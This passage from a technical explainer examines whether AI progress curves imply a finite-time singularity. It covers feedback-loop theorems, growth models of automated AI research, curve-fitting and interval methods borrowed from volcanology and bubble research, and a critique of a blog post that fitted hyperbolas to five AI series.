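In this setting, the range between exponential growth and a pole is narrow. A growth rate of y·ln y·ln(ln y) also produces no pole, and neither do the rates made by multiplying in further nested logarithms, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 does produce one. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) had already used the integral test and noted that no single function marks the border between growth rates that produce a pole and those that don't.

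The integral runs to infinity, so whether a pole exists depends on how f behaves at levels far above anything in the data. This is the most awkward problem for curve fitting. An r of 1.3 measured between 2023 and 2026 is some evidence for a pole, but there may not be one if feedback weakens later. There can also be a pole when r is below 1 in the data, if feedback later strengthens enough.

### Feedback that arrives in steps

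Differential equations also assume that every tiny improvement feeds back at once. An AI company has to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Suppose y increases by y² in each development cycle. Starting from 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is roughly double-exponential growth, and y is finite after any number of cycles. The differential equation dy/dt = y², also starting from 1, diverges at time 1. If each cycle takes one unit of time, the stepwise version has only reached 2 by then.

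No choice of f changes this. A finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity, so a pole requires infinitely many loops before t0, and the loops must get shorter. Ord calls the time per loop the generation time and proves a theorem with two conditions. Growth diverges at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to an infinite total.

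A pole requires both conditions, as two of his examples show. In one, the nth loop takes 1/n units of time and multiplies y by 2^y. The times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite sum, so there is no pole despite the extremely fast growth. In the other, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to y. Those times add up to about 101 units, and y passes every finite level before then, even though it gains less on each loop.

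Ord also retells a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory. In it, computing speed doubles every two years, following a version of Moore's law. AI systems then take over the work of improving computers, and they run on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on.

| Doublings completed | Years taken by the latest | Years elapsed | Computing speed |
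|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 16 |
| all | – | 4 | infinite |

Every point lies on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), so this is the case r = 2 and q = 1 again, now with a mechanism that explains it. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed does not have to double each time to produce a pole. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the waits are 2, 1/2, 2/9 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the waits add up to infinity and there is no pole.

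Real chips need factories, and a new manufacturing process takes years. Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a floor, and any floor above zero rules out a pole, however much each loop achieves. He concludes that feedback loops normally produce superexponential growth without a pole. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a compatible result from an equation with a built-in delay. If an improvement leads to further improvement twice its size, after allowing for rising difficulty, its effect can at most double per development cycle, however much research effort is added.

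The theorem also gives some reason to doubt that METR's time-horizon series has a pole. As Ord points out, the time horizon measures duration rather than speed, so there is no direct reason for its growth to drive generation times towards zero.

### The economic argument for r above 1

Economists have a more specific argument for superexponential growth, which starts from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In semi-endogenous growth theory, as economists call it, new ideas come from researchers and get harder to find:

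dy/dt = δ·L^λ·y^(1−β)

Here y is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The power λ is at most 1 and allows for duplication, since twice as many people working at once make less than twice the progress. The power β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. Technology has kept growing exponentially only because the number of researchers has grown too.

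AI changes L. Let y be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that a given stock of chips can supply. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to y, and substituting this gives

r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, and q is 1/(λ − β). The familiar curve 1/(t0 − t) is the simplest hyperbola, but it is also the most extreme one this model allows, because it requires λ = 1 and β = 0, which means no duplication and ideas that never get harder to find.

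*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a version that can be checked by hand. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Each lasts three quarters as long as the one before, so all of them together take 8 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. In the explosive case, λ is 1 and β is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585, so r is about 1.4 and q is about 2.4.

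Much of this literature also uses r for the returns ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. This ratio has the same threshold of 1 as the power in the growth equation, but it is a different quantity. In the explosive example the ratio is 1.7, and substituting it for r in q = 1/(r − 1) would give 1.4 instead of 2.4.

Estimates of the returns ratio fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates it at 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists other central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Without duplication, a ratio of 1.89 gives a q of about 2 and a ratio of 1.07 gives a q of about 15, and duplication raises q further. At the same current growth rate, the pole is 15 times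 as far away with a q of 15 as with a q of 1, and over a few years of noisy data the curve with a q of 15 would look like an exponential.

### What weakens the feedback

The formula for r already accounts for duplicated research and for ideas getting harder to find. Tasks that only people can do also slow growth, because researchers must wait for them even when everything else speeds up. Tadepalli's model includes such tasks and diverges only if AI efficiency improves and the human-only share of research shrinks, both quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, which drew their inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles.

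*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up all the feedback paths from AI efficiency back to its own improvement. The total serves as r, but it can change as AI improves. Suppose a model's computing cost is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, overall efficiency at most doubles. The result is a "growth spurt", which can look hyperbolic while it lasts.

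Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how strong the feedback loop is now. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using the company's models. That works out to 9 percent per point, compounded, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. So feedback was probably too weak to explain the growth of those years by itself, although Cunningham and colleagues believe it is getting stronger.

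The standard formula also lets progress go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. If the technology for dividing up research improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual result still holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, or automation only raises the rate of exponential growth.

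Feedback through the wider economy works in the other direction. In the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), higher output funds more research, and advances in one field help others. A simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere reaches a singularity within six years. Because the simulation starts from full automation of software research, it gives little indication of how soon a pole might appear in today's data.

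### Fitting well and failing before the date

Using a hyperbola doesn't require believing that capability will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the quantity to reach infinity, and he defends them as one would an exponential model of bacteria in a dish, which works very well until the food runs short. A hyperbola could likewise describe growth across several orders of magnitude, and explain why it keeps speeding up, before other factors take over.

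Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, as before, and all the data up to year 3.75 lie on 4/(4 − t). From then on, speed doubles every three months. It is 32 at year 4, when the hyperbola is infinite, and 512 at year 5. No statistical test on the data up to year 3.75 could have detected this limit, because it had not yet affected the data.

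Ord thinks AI could plausibly follow a similar path, with growth that is first a slow exponential, then superexponential, then a faster exponential, and finally levels off. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect friction to slow growth long before the singularity, as it usually does in finite systems, and to produce an S-shaped curve.

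How much the breakdown matters for a forecast depends on q. A hyperbola with no offset reaches M times its present level after a fraction 1 − M^(−1/q) of the time left before t0. With q = 1, a thousandfold rise takes 99.9 percent of that time, so a breakdown at that level would come almost exactly at t0. With q = 15, the same rise takes only 37 percent, so growth could leave the curve long before t0.

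But if the curve may fail at any point before t0, then t0 is only the latest date by which it must have failed, and a forecast also needs an estimate of when it will fail. Von Foerster's population curve, whose fitted power of 0.990 corresponds to an r of 2.01, failed 33 years before its t0.

### Candidate forms

The table lists the forms most worth trying. The number of constants matters because each extra one lets a curve follow noise more closely. The double exponential needs three because y·ln y depends on the units of y, so a scale, S, must also be fitted. The row that combines a hyperbola with an exponential assumes q = 1. Its third constant is the shortest possible doubling time, which cannot be determined from data that predate the switch from hyperbolic to exponential growth.

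| Form | Mechanism | Constants | After the data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: a + bt | The level has no effect on growth | 2 | Gains the same amount every year |
| Quadratic: a + bt + dt² | The yearly gain rises steadily; r = 1/2 is a special case | 3 | Keeps speeding up if d is positive, but any growing exponential overtakes it |
| Exponential: A·e^(rt) | Growth proportional to the level | 2 | Keeps the same doubling time |
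| Log-quadratic: e^(a + bt + dt²) | Outside inputs raise the growth rate steadily | 3 | Overtakes every exponential if d is positive, with no date |
| Double exponential: S·e^(B·e^(st)) | Growth proportional to y·ln(y/S) | 3 | Overtakes the log-quadratic too, with no date |
| Simple hyperbola: A/(t0 − t) | Growth proportional to the square of the level | 2 | Infinite at t0 |
| General hyperbola: c + A/(t0 − t)^q | Growth proportional to (y − c)^(1 + 1/q) | 4, or 3 if c = 0 | Infinite at t0, but close to an exponential for a long time if q is large and c = 0 |
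| Logarithmic pole: a − b·ln(t0 − t) | The logarithm of a hyperbolic quantity | 3 | Infinite at t0, after a very late upturn |
| Hyperbola, then exponential | Feedback loops shorten until they reach a floor | 3 | Settles into a fast exponential |
| Logistic: L/(1 + e^(−r(t − tm))) | Exponential growth that weakens near a ceiling | 3 | Levels off at L |

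## Fitting the hyperbola and finding the uncertainty of its date

Fitting a hyperbola takes five steps.

1. Plot 1/y against time. If q is 1 and there is no offset, the points should lie close to a straight line that reaches zero at t0.
2. If the model has an offset, pick a trial date t0, find A and c by linear regression and note the RSS. Repeat this for a grid of trial dates and plot the RSS against t0. The result is the profile.
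3. Look for a lowest point inside the grid. If the lowest point is at the edge, the fit has not found a date.
4. Choose an error model, which is an assumption about how far each value tends to stray from the curve.
5. Use the profile or a bootstrap (refitting the curve to many artificial copies of the data) to find the range of plausible dates. The range may have no upper end.

The error model affects the curve as well as the range. Analysts therefore often make a quick first fit, look at the residuals (the gaps between data and curve), choose an error model and fit again.

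Three points are enough to try every step by hand. The curve 10/(10 − t) has its pole at year 10 and equals 1, 1.25 and 1.667 at years 0, 2 and 4. Suppose these values are the data and the last could be 10 percent too high or too low.

### Plotting 1/y

The reciprocal of A/(t0 − t) is (t0 − t)/A, which falls by the same amount every year. In the example, 1/y is 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so it falls by 0.1 a year and reaches zero at year 10. With noisy data, the regression line 1/y = a + bt reaches zero at t0 = −a/b. For three equally spaced points, the slope b depends only on the first and last values, and the line passes through the average of all three values at the middle date.

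| Last value | Its inverse | Slope | Average of 1/y | t0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.833 (10% higher) | 0.545 | −0.114 | 0.782 | 8.9 |
| 1.667 | 0.600 | −0.100 | 0.800 | 10 |
| 1.5 (10% lower) | 0.667 | −0.083 | 0.822 | 11.9 |

The error moves the date 1.1 years earlier or 1.9 years later, which is 19 or 31 percent of the six years between the last observation and the true pole. The later shift is larger because dividing by a slope close to zero gives a very large number. If q has some other known value, y^(−1/q) falls in a straight line instead.

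Volcanologists have used this plot for decades and call it the failure forecast method. Ground movement and small earthquakes often speed up before an eruption, much as cracks spread faster in a rock sample that is about to break. In 1988 Voight proposed a law in which the acceleration of such a signal is proportional to a power of its rate (Bell, Naylor and colleagues, 2011, *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*). This is the feedback equation dy/dt = k·y^r, with y as the rate of movement or cracking. The plot is a straight line when r = 2.

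The line can be extended to a level set in advance instead of all the way to zero. In *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, Voight and Cornelius (1991) did this and showed, in hindsight, how the method might have predicted two episodes of dome growth at Mount St Helens in 1985 and 1986 and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in 1989–90. An analyst can do the same with an AI series. On the example's curve, y reaches 10 at year 9.

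*Statistical analysis of daily seismic event rate* (Chastin and Main, 2003) compared several models of the approach to an eruption and concluded that only a short-term forecast was possible, by fitting a straight line to the inverse event rates.

### What an offset does to the date

An offset bends the line on the inverse plot, so the date has to come from the values themselves. Put the three observations at times 0, h and 2h. Under the model c + A/(t0 − t), the two increments are

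d1 = A/(t0 − h) − A/t0 = Ah / [t0(t0 − h)]

d2 = A/(t0 − 2h) − A/(t0 − h) = Ah / [(t0 − h)(t0 − 2h)]

The offset c has cancelled out. Dividing the second increment by the first also removes A and leaves r = t0/(t0 − 2h), where r is now the ratio of successive increments and not the power in the feedback equation. Solving for the date gives

t0 = 2hr/(r − 1)

In the example h is 2, so t0 = 4r/(r − 1).

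| Last value | First increment | Second increment | r | t0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.833 (10% higher) | 0.25 | 0.583 | 2.33 | 7 |
| 1.667 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 1.5 (10% lower) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | infinite |
| 1.45 (13% lower) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 | −16 |

The same 10 percent error that moved the date between 8.9 and 11.9 now moves it between 7 and infinity. At 1.5 the three points lie on a straight line, which a hyperbola can match only if its pole is infinitely far away. Lowering the value by another 3 percent, to 1.45, moves the pole to 16 years before the first observation. The fitted curve is then 3.25 − 36/(t + 16), which slows down and levels off at 3.25.

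The offset makes the date much less certain because the level of the data no longer helps determine it. Adding 100 to all three values would change c but not t0. Without an offset, the date depends on how fast 1/y falls, which two accurate observations are enough to estimate. With an offset, the date depends on how much the increments grow, and each increment is a small difference between two noisy numbers. A 10 percent error is also modest for this kind of data, since METR's intervals for the newest models are many times wider.

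### Computing the profile

The formula works only for three equally spaced points, so a longer series needs the grid. Once t0 is fixed, 1/(t0 − t) is a known number x at every date, and the model c + A·x is a straight line in x, so ordinary linear regression gives the best A and c directly. The same method works for any fixed q, with x = 1/(t0 − t)^q.

With year 20 as the trial date, the x values for the original three points are 1/20, 1/18 and 1/16, and regression gives A = 53.6 and c = −1.70. The fitted values are 0.98, 1.28 and 1.65, all within 2.5 percent of the originals, although the curve's pole is ten years too late. The residual sum of squares (RSS) is 0.0014. The table gives the RSS for other trial dates, multiplied by 1,000.

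| Trial t0 | Original values | Last value 10% higher | Last value 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 0.07 |
| No pole (straight line) | 4.6 | 18.5 | 0 |

For the original values, the profile is steep on the early side and shallow on the late side. Moving the date from year 10 to year 6 worsens the fit about as much as removing the pole altogether. This asymmetry is typical, because an early pole forces a sharp upturn that the data would already show, while late poles all produce similar curves over the period the data cover.

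In the last column, the RSS keeps falling as the trial date moves later, so a search will return the latest date it is allowed to try, whether that is year 50 or year 500. Extreme values of the other constants are another warning sign. With a trial date of 1,000, the best A is about 124,500 and the best c is about −123.5, which produce two large terms that almost cancel, leaving a line that rises from 1 to 1.5.

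A practical remedy is to space the grid evenly in 1/(t0 − t_last), where t_last is the date of the last observation. Dates 1, 2, 5 and 10 years after t_last become 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and a straight line, which has no divergence date, becomes 0. A short grid then covers both the straight line and every future date.

Didier Sornette and his colleagues have spent years on a harder version of this problem. They model a financial bubble as a price that grows faster and faster until a critical time tc, when the bubble ends in a crash or a change of growth rate. The log-periodic power law says that

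ln(price) = A + (tc − t)^m · [B + C·cos(ω·ln(tc − t) − φ)]

With m between 0 and 1, the price stays finite at tc while its slope becomes infinite. The cosine adds oscillations that get shorter as time approaches tc. When ω is about 6.35, its typical historical value, each oscillation is roughly 2.7 times shorter than the last.

The formula has seven constants. Regression can find A, B and C, but the other four need a search, and the RSS has so many local minima that researchers resorted to trial-and-error algorithms with no guarantee of finding the best fit. Filimonov and Sornette (2011) simplified the search in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*. Since C·cos(x − φ) equals C1·cos x + C2·sin x, they replaced C and φ with two constants that regression finds directly, which left only tc, m and ω to search for. They then fixed tc, found the best m and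 ω for it, and repeated this for each date on a grid.

They tried the method on six-month windows of the Shanghai stock index from 1999 to 2011, with critical times up to 90 days ahead. At any given critical time, the search over m and ω never found more than three distinct minima, and most windows that qualified as bubbles had only one. The formula usually fitted windows with two or three minima badly. The hyperbola with an offset is even easier to fit because it has a single best fit at a fixed t0 and q. Several dips in its profile would be a reason to check the data again before choosing the deepest.

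### Choosing an error model

Least squares gives a gap of 0.1 between the curve and a data point the same weight wherever it occurs. This is right only if errors have the same typical size throughout the series, and many series need a different assumption.

| Error model | Where it fits | What the program minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Errors have the same typical size at every level | Squared gaps |
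| Proportional | Values are known to within a percentage or a factor, as with time horizons | Squared gaps between logarithms |
| Poisson | Counts of independent events | Roughly, squared gaps divided by the fitted count |

Under the Poisson model, the typical error is the square root of the expected count. It is 10 for a count of 100 (10%) and 100 for a count of 10,000 (1%). Counts of papers usually scatter more than this, because papers arrive in batches around conferences and fashionable topics. If the residuals are larger than the Poisson model predicts, the model needs extra variance, or its range of dates will be too narrow.

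A fit to 1/y assumes that errors have a constant size after inversion. This is rarely true, and the fitted date is biased as a result. Suppose the true curve is 10/(10 − t), which diverges at year 10, and it is measured at year 0, when its value is 1, and at year 8, when its value is 5. Each measurement is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or too low. The early inverse is then 0.67 or 2, with an average of 1.33 instead of 1. The late inverse is 0.18 or 0.22, with an average very close to the correct 0.2. The line through these averages is too steep and reaches zero at year 9.4 instead of year 10.

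Bell and colleagues measured this bias in simulations with a failure on day 1,000. They generated 200 series of strain rates with small constant errors and applied the failure forecast method to each series as it grew. In the last third of the period, the forecast date was too early in every series, and the bias persisted up to the day of failure. Forecast dates from simulated earthquake counts were also too early, and they varied widely.

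Their solution was a generalised linear model, a form of regression that doesn't require transforming the data. It fits the rate as (a + bt)^(−p), with errors of constant variance for strain and Poisson errors for earthquakes, and takes the failure time as −a/b. Standard statistics packages can do this. In another 1,000 simulated series, the average error was close to zero and the scatter was much smaller.

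The generalised linear model also came closer than the older method to the true failure time in two laboratory experiments on sandstone. For the 1989 eruption of Etna, both methods gave dates that were too early, but the generalised linear model's were closer. The older method often gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made. The exponent was set in advance in all of these tests, which makes the task easier than it is for a new AI series.

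In the three-point example, it is natural to assume proportional errors. Fitting the logarithms, with no offset, gives dates of 8.7 and 12.1 for the two altered series, compared with 8.9 and 11.9 from the inverse plot. The differences are small, but the series rises by only two thirds. The choice of method would matter far more across the hundredfold range of METR's horizons.

### Turning the profile into a range of dates

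A profile shows how well each date fits, and an error model makes it possible to judge how much worse a fit has to be before its date becomes implausible. Suppose the errors are independent, normally distributed and of constant but unknown size. The relative likelihood of a date, which compares how probable the data are under that date and under the best one, is then

R(t0) = (lowest RSS / RSS at t0)^(n/2)

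where n is the number of observations. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, keep every date with an R above 0.05. With 10 observations, this includes all dates whose RSS is up to 82 percent above the minimum. With 20 observations the margin is 35 percent, and with 50 it is 13 percent.

When the likelihood profile is smooth and symmetrical, a 5 percent cut-off gives a confidence interval of nearly 99 percent, not 95. A cut-off of about 15 percent gives roughly 95 percent confidence. Profiles of t0 are often neither smooth nor symmetrical, so Filimonov and colleagues report likelihood intervals without converting them to confidence intervals.

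A curve with three constants passes through three points exactly, so the fit can't be used to estimate the size of their errors. If the error size σ is known from elsewhere, the 0.05 cut-off allows the RSS to exceed its minimum by about 6σ². For σ = 0.02, which is 1 to 2 percent of the values in the example, the offset model allows dates from 6.6 to 31. For σ = 0.03, it allows every date after 5.8, the straight line, and every date more than about a century before the first observation. The curves with those early dates are just starting to level off.

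Statisticians have known about these odd-looking ranges since the 1940s. They arise because the date −a/b is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and its denominator might be zero. *Ratios*, a guide by Franz (2007), recommends Fieller's theorem, which finds all the ratios compatible with the data. The resulting set has an upper and a lower end only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Otherwise it can consist of two separate pieces that extend to infinity, or include every number, as *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) also explains.

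Suppose each value in the three-point example without an offset has a typical error of 10 percent. The slope of 1/y is then about 3.4 times its standard error, and Fieller's method gives a 95 percent interval for the date from 7.2 to 19.9, which extends 2.8 years below the true date and almost ten years above it. If the errors exceed about 17 percent, the interval has no upper end. With an offset, the corresponding test is whether the second increment is significantly larger than the first, and errors above roughly 2.7 percent remove the upper end.

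Many programs avoid unbounded ranges by printing t0 plus or minus two standard errors, which is always finite. Franz cites a theorem that any method unable to produce unbounded ranges for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Dropping every series whose range is unbounded causes a similar failure, because the 95 percent intervals that are published may contain the true date much less than 95 percent of the time.

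The bootstrap estimates the range by simulation. A common version takes the residuals from the best fit, redraws them at random with replacement, adds them to the fitted curve and fits the model again. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a few thousand dates. If neighbouring errors are correlated, as in overlapping 12-month totals, the analyst should redraw blocks of consecutive residuals instead of single ones.

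Refits with no future pole have to stay in the results, with their dates counted as infinitely late. For the three-point example with an offset and 10 percent errors in every value, about 30 percent of the artificial series have no upward bend, so any range meant to cover the middle 90 percent of outcomes has no upper end. Deleting those refits, or recording them at the edge of the grid, would wrongly make the range finite. The theorem also applies to the standard bootstrap when every refit returns a finite ratio. Franz describes a version that avoids this by resampling the test statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio.

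### Two dates for one bubble

A single best date can mean little, as Filimonov and colleagues showed with the Shanghai stock market. The index rose by about 150 percent in a year, peaked on 12 June 2015 and then lost 32 percent by 8 July. They fitted the bubble formula to the 180 days up to the peak. The RSS was lowest, at 0.0597, for a critical time of 8 July. A second minimum at 18 June had an RSS of 0.0604, about 1 percent higher, and a relative likelihood of 0.64.

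An ordinary profile treats the best values of the remaining constants as certain, so it tends to overstate how precisely the data determine the date. A modified profile likelihood corrects for this by penalising dates according to how the uncertainty in the other constants affects the fit. Least squares had preferred 8 July, but the modified likelihood favoured 18 June, with a relative likelihood of 1 against 0.91 for 8 July. The market had turned six days before 18 June, and by 8 July the index had already reached the bottom of its first fall.

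The date also depended on how much history the fit included. Windows of up to 160 days put the critical time close to the day of the analysis. Windows of 180 to 350 days favoured dates 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days ahead, and longer windows gave no stable date. For windows above 550 days, the best date lay beyond the 150-day limit of the search. The program set the likelihood to 1 at that limit and drew a convincing but meaningless interval around it. Someone fitting an AI series can run the same check by changing where the series starts and recording each new t0.

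In a test on artificial prices with a known critical time, the method failed to find the date 192 and 161 days in advance, partly because its search could not extend that far ahead. At 131 and 100 days, the longer windows began to converge on the right date, and by 70 and 39 days, shorter ones had too. In the real bubbles, windows of different lengths continued to give different dates. Filimonov and colleagues suspect that the formula only approximates how prices move. Any interval calculated from the formula would leave out that error.

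### When the growth itself is random

The methods so far treat the curve as fixed and the scatter as measurement error, so perfect measurements would give the exact date. But if chance affects growth itself, a breakthrough that comes early brings all later ones forward, and the date is uncertain even with perfect data. *Volcanic eruption time forecasting using a stochastic enhancement* models this by adding random noise to the growth equation of the failure forecast method.

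*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as a series of improvements that arrive at random, each making the next likely to come sooner. In its main example, each improvement doubles capability, and the feedback is equivalent to a q of about 2.6. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the pole is 19 months away on average, but the middle 90 percent of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months. This uncertainty remains even when every constant is known exactly.

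Waiting for more data narrows the range of possible dates, but the range stays just as wide relative to the time left. When the expected doubling time has fallen to one month, the average time left is 4.2 months, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 months.

Uncertainty about the strength of feedback has a larger effect on late dates. If the feedback might be only just strong enough for a pole, the chance of waiting longer than some long time T falls in proportion to 1/T, so doubling T only halves it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a published range of estimates for the returns ratio. Among the cases that have a pole, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15 percent take more than five years, 7 percent take more than ten, and the average is infinite. They do not offer these numbers as forecasts of AI, but such a long tail is a good reason to summarise bootstrap dates by a median and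 percentiles, because the average of a few thousand refits would depend mostly on a handful of very late ones.

Forecasts of simulated eruptions show similar limits close to the event. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) examined simulated 500-day sequences that followed the assumed law exactly, with randomness only in the timing of individual earthquakes. When the exponent was known, 10 percent of forecasts made 25 days before the eruption were more than 8 days early or late. When the fit also had to estimate the exponent, 10 percent were off by more than 18 days, or 72 percent of the time remaining. Real sequences departed systematically from the law and gave larger errors, especially near the eruption.

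Volcanologists and bubble researchers are now testing these methods together on Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) fit the log-periodic formula to weekly data on seafloor uplift and earthquakes. They estimate the range of dates using a bootstrap, the modified profile likelihood and quantile regression, which fits curves through the lower, middle and upper parts of the scatter and collects the date each one gives.

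The bootstrap uses only 20 refits, which is enough for a rough median and quartiles but too few to estimate the extremes well. If the estimated m is above 1, the slope no longer diverges at tc, and the team sensibly takes this as a sign that no critical time can be foreseen from the present data.

The team had sealed twelve forecasts by 8 November 2026. It keeps the dates secret but publishes a digital fingerprint of each document, which would expose any later change to the text. Lei and colleagues have promised to release all the forecasts after the next eruption, including those that turn out to be wrong.

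## A published case: five AI series and one date in 2034

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post from February 2026, fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress to derive a date for the singularity, a Tuesday in 2034, and includes a countdown in milliseconds. The post is partly a joke, and Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged". But Pedersen also explains the method, reports which series failed and admits most of the weaknesses, which makes the post a good case to examine.

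| Series | What it measures | Change before fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU scores | Correct answers on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | None |
| Tokens per dollar | How much text a dollar buys from an AI model (a token is a short piece of text) | Logarithm |
| Release gaps | Time between major model releases | Inverted, so that shorter gaps score higher |
| "Emergent" papers | arXiv papers about emergent AI behaviour in the past 12 months | None |
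| Copilot's share of code | Share of users' code that GitHub's AI assistant writes | None |

Pedersen then rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling does not change the best-fit date for an individual series, but taking logarithms can. Pedersen used the logarithm of tokens per dollar because the values span five orders of magnitude, and one very cheap model, Gemini Flash, would otherwise have dominated the fit.

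"Inverted" could mean subtracting each gap between releases from a constant, or dividing 1 by each gap, as Korotayev did with his historical milestones. The two methods give very different curves. If the gap shrinks by two months every year, from 10 months to 8, 6, 4 and 2, subtraction gives a straight line, while division gives an exact hyperbola with a pole in year 5.

### One date for all five

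The model is a hyperbola with q = 1. Each series has its own offset c and scale A, but all five share one divergence date, t0. Pedersen found that choosing t0 to minimize total RSS always pushes it to infinity, or in practice to the edge of the search grid. Pedersen's explanation is that hyperbolas with distant divergence dates are close to straight lines, which fit noisy data well.

The table gives the RSS for several shared dates, using two made-up series measured at years 0, 2 and 4. One series speeds up and the other slows down by the same amount.

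| Trial t0 | Speeding up: 0, 0.25, 1 | Slowing down: 0, 0.75, 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.087 |
| No pole (straight line) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

A pole at year 6 fits the first series perfectly, but a line fits the second series better than any pole does, and the total error is lowest with no pole. If the second series were exactly straight (0, 0.5, 1), the best shared date would only move from year 6 to about year 10. So if one of Pedersen's series bends upward and the total error is still lowest with the pole at infinity, at least one of the others must be slowing down. MMLU is the most likely one, because its scores are close to their maximum.

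### The R² rule

Pedersen's solution was to fit each series separately and plot R² against the trial date. R² is highest where the RSS is lowest, so the plot is the RSS profile turned upside down. A series counts only if its R² peaks at a finite date, a rule Pedersen words as "no signal, no vote". If R² keeps rising as the date moves later, the series is excluded.

Only the paper count passed, so its peak became the date of the singularity. Pedersen also removed one series at a time to see how far the date moved. It jumped to the search boundary when the paper count was removed. Removing any other series didn't change the date, which was certain in advance because those series weren't used to calculate it.

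The rule prevents the bad mistake of reporting the edge of the search grid as a finding. But it compares a hyperbola only with other hyperbolas and, at the far end, with a straight line, so any series that bends upward can pass. The formula for three equally spaced points, which is t0 = 4r/(r − 1) when they are two years apart, shows the result for two curves that have no pole.

| True curve | Values at years 0, 2 and 4 | Ratio of increments, r | "Singularity" | True value on that date |
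|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola, t² | 0, 4, 16 | 3 | Year 6 | 36 |
| Exponential, e^(t/2) | 1, 2.72, 7.39 | 2.72 | Year 6.3 | 24 |

Three points always allow a perfect fit, but the problem remains after adding the parabola's values at years 1 and 3. The hyperbola's R² then peaks at 0.996 for a pole near year 6.65, compared with 0.92 for the straight line, which is a clear signal under Pedersen's rule. Fitting a parabola as well would have exposed the problem, because its R² is exactly 1.

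The exponential example matters more for the published date. The rule gives e^(t/2) a pole near year 6.3, but the logarithm of that series is a straight line, which fails. Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar but not of the paper count, so exponential growth would have passed in the paper count but not in tokens per dollar. Anyone with the data can check this by rerunning the fit on the logarithm of the paper count. If the peak disappears, the paper count gave no evidence of growth faster than exponential.

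Pedersen deliberately left out exponentials and polynomials because they never reach infinity at a finite date. That explains the choice of a hyperbola but isn't evidence that the data follow one. It also means the fit can estimate when a singularity will happen, but not whether one will. The post proposes that better AI produces better research tools, which then produce better AI. This feedback could justify a hyperbola for capability, but the capability series failed the test, and the series that passed counts papers.

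### Choosing the series after the fit

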